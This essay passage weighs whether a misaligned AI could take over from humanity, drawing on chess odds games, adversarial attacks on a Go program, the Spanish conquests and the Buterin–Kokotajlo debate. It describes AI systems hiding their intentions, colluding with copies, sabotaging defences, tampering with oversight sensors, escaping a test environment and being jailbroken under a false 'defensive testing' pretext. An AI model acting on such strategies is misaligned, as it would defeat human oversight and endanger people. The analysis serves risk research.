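Five short conversations about puzzles are a poor guide to an assistant that has managed someone's work for years. Such an assistant may not have to persuade its user, who may willingly leave many decisions to it. But people's long relationships with each other can also work against an AI. The debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. If the guard asks his wife about the stranger first, for example, she might sway him more than an AI that can out-argue a world champion.

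## Intelligence against money, numbers and position

Being clever or persuasive helps an agent in a struggle for power, but Grace notes that money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and not facing discrimination help too. An AI system may start at a disadvantage in all of these. The argument for catastrophe depends on greater intelligence eventually outweighing such disadvantages, and Grace knows of no reason to think it will.

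She separates two claims within this assumption, using two imaginary rivals called Charlotte and David.

- Control leads to more control. If Charlotte has more control than David now, she will have an even greater share later.
- Intelligence leads to more control. If Charlotte is more intelligent than David now, she will have a greater share later, even if David starts with more of everything else.

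These claims lead to opposite predictions when the more intelligent rival is also the weaker one, as an AI system that starts with no money or allies would be. If control leads to more control, people should pull further ahead of the AI. The argument that AI would take over therefore depends on intelligence outweighing people's advantage at first, since the AI's own growing control would help it only later.

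Suppose David has 1,000 times as much money as Charlotte, and that his money grows by 3% a year while hers, thanks to her intelligence, grows by 5%. She will catch up after

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 359 years

If her money doubled every year instead, she would catch up in only about ten years. But if she earned 5% and David used his wealth to hire advisers who raised his own return to 5%, she would never catch up. Whether intelligence wins therefore depends on how much more it speeds up the growth of power than existing power does.

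### Do the cleverest people end up in charge?

Grace thinks the evidence does not favour intelligence. People compete with mosquitoes and have not managed to get rid of them. Elephants are much smarter than gnats, but they do not rule gnats or obviously have more control over their environment, though this example is weak because the two animals hardly compete.

Grace's examples from human society are more relevant. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only a little smarter than average. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace also observes that many people whose abilities make them very successful, such as actors and comedians, succeed by displaying those abilities. Engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make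 decisions about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous. She allows that this may only be because some fields give most of their rewards to a few stars.

Barak and Edelman add data on Swedish men from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The military tested almost every young man at about 18. The table compares the average scores of men in several occupations with their annual earnings in kronor. A score one standard deviation above the mean is higher than about 84% of the population.

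| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The men in the first three rows make decisions that affect more people or take longer to show results. They earn more than the others but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that societies and firms do not choose their most intelligent members as leaders. They also see very little evidence that a talent for leadership is as measurable or transferable as a talent for chess, since many successful leaders have failed in a second job that looked similar.

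But in the same data, people in higher positions have higher scores. Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees average only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees average 0.6. The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it looks, because medical schools select students largely by grades. Doctors would therefore have high scores even if extra intelligence made little difference to their work.

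Another study based on the same tests gives a clearer picture of how much ability helps. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, followed 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 became chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. In other words, half of these executives came from the top 17% of men and half from the other 83%. A man in the top group was therefore

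(0.50 ÷ 0.17) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 4.9

times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it. That is a substantial advantage, but it is far from a guarantee.

The military also measured height, and psychologists interviewed each man to assess traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. These non-cognitive traits were better than cognitive ability at predicting who would become a chief executive. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% on a combination of all three measures. More than 100 times as many managers scored higher than that but did not become head of a large company during the seven years of the study. The three measures explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received. Adams and colleagues suggest that these traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

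### What human differences can reveal about AI

The Swedish results reflect both what ability makes possible and what people want. Many clever people would rather do research than run a company. A power-seeking AI would be more like clever people who are also ruthlessly ambitious, and neither study isolates that group. If such people do much better than the average clever person, the data understate how much intelligence would help a power-seeking AI.

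Test scores are also a poor stand-in for the advantages that AI might have. The military tested reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, but none of the men could think a hundred times faster than his rivals or make a thousand copies of himself. However, an AI system's abilities might themselves make people cautious about giving it power, whereas a high score did not make anyone distrust the men.

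The main objection to all this evidence is that the cleverest and least clever humans are almost identical on the scale that matters for AI, so comparing them cannot show what a much larger difference would do. Grace replies that human performance often varies a lot. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone who plays random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, according to guesses on an internet forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach world-champion level until 1997.

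The strongest chess engines are now rated about 700 points above the best human rating ever, a gap only about a third as wide as the range of human ratings. But chess players also differ in how much they have practised. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Henion (2016), in *Study links intelligence and chess skill*, report that both intelligence and practice matter, so the wide range of chess skill does not prove that people differ as widely in intelligence.

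This distinction may not matter much for AI, which can get its advantage from training as well as from raw ability. The difference between chess skill and power is a bigger problem. Skill decides almost everything in chess, where a player rated 2,000 points below his opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. No comparable gap in intelligence gives one person such reliable control over another, probably in part because chess players start with equal pieces, while people start with unequal resources.

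### Chess with missing pieces

A stronger chess player can even up a game by giving "odds", which means starting without one or more pieces. Games played at odds make it possible to measure how much skill a given amount of material is worth.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes using odds to test a claim about AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In Miles's view, there was no point in working out the details of the fight, because the amateur would lose. titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, played against Stockfish, an engine rated about 3550. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him roughly one chance in a million.

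| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Queen | 90% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| Rook | 2% |

He tried to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, by the usual count in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 points against 18. He would still lead by 9 points, but that lead would have grown from 30% to 50% of Stockfish's total, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

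Against Stockfish, an extra rook helped titotal far less than two extra bishops, though it is worth only one point less. He explains that a rook spends the opening stuck in a corner, so he was in effect playing with equal pieces until he could bring it out. By then he had usually lost most of his lead. Similarly, an army that takes a month to mobilise may be of little use in a week-long conflict.

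He concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. This is surely right, since nobody can win at chess with only a king. It is hard to say where the limit lies, and later results have moved it a long way.

Stockfish was not designed to play without a queen. Like other ordinary engines, it assumes that its opponent will find the best reply to every move. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so it has little basis for choosing the one most likely to confuse a human. Leela, an open-source engine, now has versions specially designed to give odds. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that extra calculation helped these versions only up to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, or 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, their play became more like an ordinary engine's and their results got worse. A new search method that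 avoided this problem added about 150 Elo points against human opponents online.

These versions can beat some of the best players in the world in fast games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (May 2025) reported that Leela had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in blitz games (a few minutes per player) that it started without a knight. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, adds that Nakamura later lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela started without a rook. In an even faster match in which Leela started without its queen, he managed only a draw, whereas an amateur had beaten Stockfish without its queen nine times out of ten.

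People tend to lose these games by accumulating small errors. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that playing Leela "feels like playing chess while tired". More time helps a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds in which the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, against players with an average rating of 2166. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

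In those slow games Leela performed like a player rated 2321, and in blitz at the same odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, like one rated 2909. The extra thinking time was therefore worth almost 600 Elo points to the humans. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds, and with a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, at knight odds.

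Practice also helps the human player. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a blitz contest in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up a knight. Of the several grandmasters and many other strong players who tried, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won more games than he lost. He won by 20 to 14 after a losing record on his first day, and he credited his many earlier games against the queen-odds version.

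Two features of these results seem likely to carry over to other contests. First, resources are worth more to people who know how to use them. A grandmaster quoted by titotal estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a weaker player at international-master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Humanity's money and armies would protect it only as far as people used them competently. Second, a slow contest favours the side with more resources, because people have time to find the right moves. Organised humanity would have a better chance in a conflict with AI that lasted years than in one that lasted minutes.

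Other features of chess are less realistic. titotal notes that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, which he expects to favour the more intelligent side. But that side could also start with a disadvantage far greater than a missing queen. A rogue AI that people discovered early might face every army in the world while still relying on humans for electricity and computers. In chess, both players know that the game has begun, but one reader objected that an AI might not reveal itself while it was weak, since detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence.

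The same reader pointed out that strategy video games often give computer players extra resources at the harder settings, and humans reliably beat them anyway. Humans are the cleverer side with fewer resources in these games, and their success fits the Leela results because they learn a particular computer opponent's habits and exploit them.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The weaker side can also win by finding a flaw. In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a flaw in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. The program does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. This "cyclic attack" worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million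 positions per move. One of the researchers learned to perform the attack without computer help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

However, finding this method took more than human ingenuity. The researchers trained a second AI to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. Once the second AI had found the method, a human could understand and copy it.

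Developers have since found the flaw surprisingly hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

- KataGo's developer trained it on positions from the attack. The original attacker then never won, but after further training it won 92% of its games. This extra training took only 8% as much computing power as the defence had.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of its games against the final defender, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, though it did less well when the defender searched more deeply.
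- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the original design was to blame. Cyclic attacks beat the new program too.

The defences did make attacks harder. The best attacker won 56% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024, which was searching about 65,000 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw, in which the program gives away two stones for no reason, with disastrous results. No complete fix appears to have come out since.

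So a system can be far better than any human on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. If a future AI has flaws like these, people might defeat it without matching its general ability, but they would need a chance to find the flaws first. The Go researchers could query the program as often as they liked and lose as many games as necessary. An AI company could do the same with a stored copy of a rogue system, if the system had not changed much since the company made the copy. An AI system could also rehearse against copies of its targets' software.

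### The Spanish conquests

The conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are the best-known cases of a tiny force overcoming a vast one, and they show that numbers and wealth are not decisive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, while the emperor's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.

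But the Spaniards' advantage was in technology and knowledge, not intelligence. They had steel weapons, horses, ships and some guns, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The conquests therefore show that this kind of advantage can overcome a large disadvantage in numbers. They are evidence about AI only if its intelligence gives it a similar advantage.

The Spaniards also had a great deal of local help. The people of Tlaxcala, long-standing enemies of the Aztecs, joined Cortés after fighting him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, and he might not have survived if Tlaxcala had not taken him in. By most estimates, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies when he returned to besiege the city. The conquest was more a war between local powers than a victory of 1,000 people over an empire, and a small group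 of foreigners who held a key position in that war ended up in charge.

Tlaxcala's alliance with the Spanish was understandable, because it wanted to defeat an enemy it knew and could not easily foresee what Spanish rule would bring. An AI system might find allies in the same way, by offering one country or company a decisive advantage over its rival. Unlike Cortés, it might not have to reveal that it was taking part in the conflict.

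Disease also helped the Spaniards a great deal. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro came. The Spaniards did not plan any of this, and many of them were immune because they had survived smallpox as children. A hostile AI would not have this advantage unless it made a pathogen itself. It would not catch the disease, but it might still be harmed if the people who ran its power stations fell ill.

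Pizarro's most important move depended on position. Atahualpa came to meet him in a town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, and the Spaniards seized the emperor. Because the empire was so centralised, they could use his authority for months while his subjects collected a ransom. A modern state spreads authority among more people, so capturing or impersonating one leader would probably achieve less. But some systems are still highly centralised, including the computer networks that many states and companies use to send orders.

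The Spaniards had a base that their enemies could not reach, an advantage that a rogue AI might lack. Ships brought Cortés more men, horses and gunpowder from the Caribbean, and the Aztecs had no way to attack Cuba. If an AI system ran only in known data centres, its opponents could reach it from the start. The conquest of Peru also took much longer than the capture of Atahualpa suggests. The Incas besieged the Spaniards in Cusco in 1536, and their last independent stronghold did not fall until 1572.

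Famous victories also make the odds of success look better than they were. Pizarro's first expedition south, in 1524, turned back after hunger and fighting. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

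## Defence by institutions and rival AI systems

The Aztecs and Incas fought the Spaniards without ships, steel or horses of their own. People facing a hostile AI might be better off because they would have AI systems too, and the advances that strengthened the attacker could also strengthen the defence. How much this would help depends on how far those systems lagged behind the attacker and whether they sided with people or with it.

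### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI development. In its pessimistic ending, the fictional American company OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and builds a superintelligence that it wrongly believes is aligned. By 2030 an AI named Consensus-1 controls the world. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

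Most critics of AI 2027 attacked its timetable. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects slower progress too, but he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

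Against a biological attack, Buterin suggests cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and better immune protection. He guesses that these would cut the spread of airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which together make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, roughly the level at which outbreaks die out. But the three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles.

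Buterin thinks such a war would be extremely dangerous for people, but that defences good enough to make an attack likely to fail at least in part could deter an AI from trying. Deterrence works best against an AI with a lot to lose. An AI that already held a powerful position might prefer to keep it, while one that expected its developers to replace it next month might attack anyway.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. While only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, it will find many bugs. But once developers have one too, they can run it on their code before release, and eventually there should be almost nothing left for an attacker to find. He expects two exceptions, which are programs whose purpose is hard to specify and unimportant software whose makers would rather add features than remove flaws. He thinks neither exception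 covers the systems that keep people alive. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed could not make those systems secure, then superintelligence would be less powerful than it is in the scenario.

Buterin wants anyone facing a superintelligent persuader to have a slightly less intelligent analyser on their side. In a short crisis, it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and company staff who make the important decisions.

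Buterin says all these defences depend on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control everyone responsible for physical security, be able to disable every country's or city's defences at once by hacking, or control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, since governments might all come to depend on one supplier.

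### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that the scenario contains no contradiction. The new medicines and materials do arrive, but nearly all of them come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AI systems, which are working together towards misaligned goals and would build the defences badly or not at all. Buterin's challenge about the 100 million copies has the same weakness, because the copies that could perhaps write perfectly secure code are also the ones planning the attack.

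The AI safety researcher Abram Demski made a similar argument in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. He thinks it is a mistake to pick holes in one plan of attack, because a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any that people can think of. This argument is hard to answer, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the dispute is about whether a superintelligence could always find a plan that works against a prepared world.

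Tom Davidson, who also studies AI risk, suggested a way to notice if an AI failed to build the defences. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI's list lacked, the staff would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and they could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo doubts that this evidence would persuade enough people. He says that outside experts could list the best ways for OpenAI to avoid accumulating unaccountable power, and that the company is quite possibly doing none of the top ten. Yet few people conclude from this that OpenAI is evil, because reasonable people disagree about priorities. An AI could similarly fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it.

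Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that the strength of the pressure matters. OpenAI can ignore a few non-profits much more easily than it could ignore the US government and most of civil society. If everyone at OpenBrain demanded real defences, their AI would face the stronger kind of pressure. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not. Davidson himself thought a company was unlikely to go to so much trouble.

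Davidson's test would work much better for some defences than for others. People can count air filters and measure whether they clean the air, but they cannot easily tell whether an AI has left one subtle flaw in millions of lines of code. The simple physical measures on Buterin's list may therefore be the most valuable against an untrustworthy AI, even if a trustworthy AI could design something far more sophisticated.

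Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection concerned how people respond to danger. If defensive AI tends to keep ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the psychosis that chatbots can induce, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He noted that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic for today's institutions to carry out in a short time. He answers that the scenario does not describe today's world. However, faster technology does not automatically make governments faster.

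Finally, defences that hold may only postpone defeat. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's preconditions could prevent Consensus-1 from winning a sudden, total victory, but he does not accept that they would stop it from winning the war. He says that even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it might still have to beat an army of robots built by the combined industries of the United States and China.

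### How much a lead is worth

Kokotajlo grants that an aligned AI belonging to a rival company could foil any particular attack, given careful preparation, but he worries that it would be too far behind. He thinks a lead of six months is probably too big, since the stronger AI could think of something the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even during an intelligence explosion. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay a company by more than three months.

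Davidson replied that a six-month delay matters less if both a takeover and the defences against it require years of physical construction. Suppose each side needs 24 months to build what it needs, and the defenders start six months late. When the attacker finishes, the defenders have done 18 months of work, three-quarters of the total, and may be able to resist seriously. But if the attacker needs only three weeks and a network connection, it finishes before the defenders start.

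The pace of progress also changes what a lead is worth. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, six months would contain

6 × 10 = 60 months

of progress at the present rate. A company that trailed by half a year would then be five years behind in today's terms.

Several groups have measured how far the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, now scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November.

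Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had earlier estimated the gap on offensive cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

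| Open-weight models | Ability measured | Gap behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one, December 2026 | General | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best available, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Leading models, July 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

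By Kokotajlo's standard, a defence that relied on open-weight models would be likely to fail, especially in cybersecurity. But his condition concerns rival companies, whose models are closer in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points, so a gap of 3 points corresponds to roughly six weeks. The three companies' public models were therefore well within three months of each other.

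These figures probably understate how far the defenders' systems would lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company's unreleased model went rogue, the systems available to everybody else could be further behind it than public comparisons show. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. Nobody has measured how the gaps change during an intelligence explosion, when Kokotajlo expects them to matter most.

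Buterin concludes that hostility to open-weight AI has become riskier, because defence is hopeless mainly if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agrees on this. But a model that anyone can download also helps attackers, which became a practical problem for computer security in 2026.

### Attack and defence in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it could break into computer systems with little human help. The company instead gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a freely available model, had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of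 the time. Anthropic published the paper and competes with the model's developer, but the paper acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

This episode supports Buterin's claim that finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The attack on HAWK is similar, since AI found the weakness before anyone used HAWK. However, the defenders had a head start only because the company with the strongest model wanted to help them. If that model had been hostile and free to act, it would have had the same months to exploit 10,000 unrepaired flaws.

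Defenders must also repair flaws once they are found. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", and the strain on the specialists who respond to such emergencies. He thinks the system seemed to be working, because more people and money were going into repairs, but he expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

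Security updates can also cause damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. As AI finds more flaws, organisations have to install more updates and have less time to test each one.

A published repair can also reveal the flaw it removes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, shows that a freely available model can turn a published fix into a working attack before users have received the update. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a hospital takes 30 days to install each fix and an attacker needs two days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is then exposed for 28 days. With 20 such fixes a year, that comes to

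20 × 28 = 560 days

of exposure, so the hospital would nearly always have at least one known hole in its defences. Buterin's end state, in which developers remove the bugs before they release a program, would avoid this. But hospitals and power companies still run a great deal of old software, and an attacker does not have to wait for them to replace it.

AI has moved from helping hackers to doing most of the hacking. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, describes two steps in this change. The first was a large espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in the autumn of 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. The human attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and they stepped in only for a few important decisions. The second was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model found previously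 unknown vulnerabilities by itself, left its test environment and entered another organisation's network.

So the ordinary defences of 2026 do not reliably stop a capable model, even one that breaks in while pursuing a test task. But these models weren't trying to gain power, and in both cases people noticed the break-in and were able to study it. A defence that depends on learning from such incidents might fail against a system that avoided detection until it was ready to act.

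### One soldier and an army

Even a fast, capable rival AI would not protect people if it joined the attacker. Demski thinks Buterin's argument needs a world with many more independent AI powers than *AI 2027* predicts. He is not sure that even thousands of AI companies would be enough, because they would all train their systems on similar data by similar methods. A fault that made one system hostile might make the others hostile too.

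In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein argued that people would keep building more capable AI until some system could overpower humanity. One commenter objected that the capability needed to do this would keep rising, because people would have other AI systems to keep each new one in check. The commenter thought the crux was whether AI systems would collude by default.

The commenter illustrated this with soldiers. For much of history, a trained soldier was only slightly more dangerous than a civilian, and a small group of civilians working together could beat one. Guns, cannons and missiles have since made each soldier vastly more powerful. A modern force far smaller than Pizarro's could probably defeat the Inca Empire. By Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to take over the world. Yet no soldier today can take over even a small city, because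 other soldiers have modern weapons too.

A military coup comes closest to a counterexample, but its leader has to win over a significant part of the army. Many coups fail because the plotters cannot coordinate or cannot trust one another, since someone who plans to break his promises to the state may also break his promises to them.

The analogy with armies works only if power is spread fairly evenly. Armies issue the same rifle to every soldier, while one AI developer may have a new capability months before the others. Soldiers also have families, neighbours and a country that they mostly want to serve, and nobody knows whether AI systems would have similar loyalties.

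Copies of one AI system might find a conspiracy much easier than soldiers do. Suppose that a plot needs n members, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it. The chance that it stays secret is

(1 − q)^n

If each member of a plot independently has a 5% chance of revealing it, a plot with 20 members has a 36% chance of staying secret, and one with 100 members has a 0.6% chance. But if the members are identical copies in identical situations, they all make the same choice, so the chance of secrecy is 95% however many there are. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they see different information and have different jobs.

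Similarity between copies of an AI system can also help the defenders. A company can put a hundred copies into different staged conspiracies, but it could not test a general's loyalty that many times without his knowing. If each copy independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. From that one report, the company would learn a good deal about all the other copies. The test fails if the system can recognise a staged plot and behave differently in a real one.

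Some researchers expect superintelligent systems to cooperate without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do. Others reply that the hard part is synchronising everyone's efforts without waste, and that reasoning better about each other's choices does not solve this. The experiments on teams of AI agents support the second view for current systems, which often cooperate badly even when they don't have to keep anything secret.

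One of the two authors replied to the commenter that collusion would become quite likely at some point, but might not be the most important crux. This author thought that AI would probably progress much faster than people's ability to deal with it, and that very fast progress would give a powerful system little reason to work within human institutions. The commenter doubted that the transition would take less than six months, but worried that society might adapt too slowly even if it took years.

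### Deals with humans

Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the resources. GideonF, another participant in the discussion, doubted this because one of the AI systems might do better by siding with humanity. If three systems took over and split everything equally, each would get a third, but one that offered to help humanity defeat the other two might get, say, 80% of all future resources in return.

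Davidson also asked why AI systems would make deals only with each other, when humans would need just one faction to inform on the rest. Humans can make their promises more credible through legal institutions they are committed to upholding, while AI systems that plan to lie and break the law to gain power have little reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win.

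The choice facing one AI system can be put as a comparison. If it cares only about its expected share of resources, it should accept the humans' offer when

chance that humans keep their word × share offered > chance that the takeover succeeds × share of the spoils

Suppose that three AI systems would split resources equally after a takeover that has a 50% chance of success. Each can expect half of a third, or about 17%. If humans offer one of them 20% and are 90% likely to honour the offer, it is worth 18%, which is slightly more. If the takeover is certain to succeed, humans have to offer at least 37%. They can therefore recruit an ally with a much smaller offer while they still have a good chance of winning without one. The offer could also be smaller if, as Davidson suggests, an AI gained little from each additional resource once it had plenty, because it might then be content with a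 small, safe share.

Thane Ruthenis argued in the same discussion that no such deal could be genuine. Humans could not enforce it or check that a superintelligence meant to keep it, and the superintelligence would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its honesty, it would rig the tools. This objection is strong against a deal that leaves humans dependent on the winner's goodwill, but weaker against a bargain in which an AI does its part immediately, such as handing over evidence of a plot in return for payment.

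But humans would have to understand the evidence. Finnveden expects that, beyond some level of AI capability, people could no longer tell which systems were misaligned when they accused each other. Davidson thought some evidence might remain simple, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. He accepted that a careful conspirator would avoid leaving such proof, but thought that avoiding it would at least rule out some of the conspirator's plans.

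Finnveden also put the chance that people would make an AI a good offer below 50%, even if the offer would save them, because he expects them to miss many other opportunities to reduce the risk. Davidson replied that a few people could make a credible offer without all of humanity agreeing, and Finnveden accepted that this might satisfy an AI with modest wants. They still disagreed about an AI that wanted most of the universe. Nobody can easily promise that much, and Finnveden would count the promise itself as a serious loss.

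A government could also try to make collusion harder in advance. Finnveden suggested it might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. Davidson sees Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project. Buterin fears that building one dominant AI would remove the countermeasures people would need if that AI turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo shares that fear but wants international regulation of AI development, partly because competing companies may not take the time to make any of their systems trustworthy.

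## What level of advantage a takeover would need

Buterin and Kokotajlo argued about a world in which superintelligence already exists. Grace's doubts mostly concern weaker systems, and she may well be right that somewhat superhuman AI could not overpower humanity. Jenner and Treutlein reply that even if she is, developers will keep building more capable systems until one can overpower humanity.

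### Will developers keep going?

Their reply has four premises.

1. AI that could overpower humanity is technically possible. Jenner and Treutlein take this for granted, though they expect many sceptics to reject it.
2. People will have reasons to build it, because some of the things they want may be harder to achieve than a takeover.
3. A system that reliably does what all of humanity cannot do must find routes that nobody has thought of. Most such routes include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people, and nobody yet knows how to make a system avoid them when the goal is hard enough.
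4. Developers will not stop in time.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. If very ambitious uses of AI turn out badly, people have a reason to hold back until they can make the systems safe. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people probably won't build a system they know will end in disaster. But developers usually learn by releasing a product, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. That approach fails if safety methods work up to some level of capability and then suddenly stop working. It also fails if nobody can see the harm. For example, an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that every trial looks successful.

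The reply is also about what happens eventually, and "eventually" can hide a lot. If the chance of a successful takeover were 1% every year, the chance of at least one within a century would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

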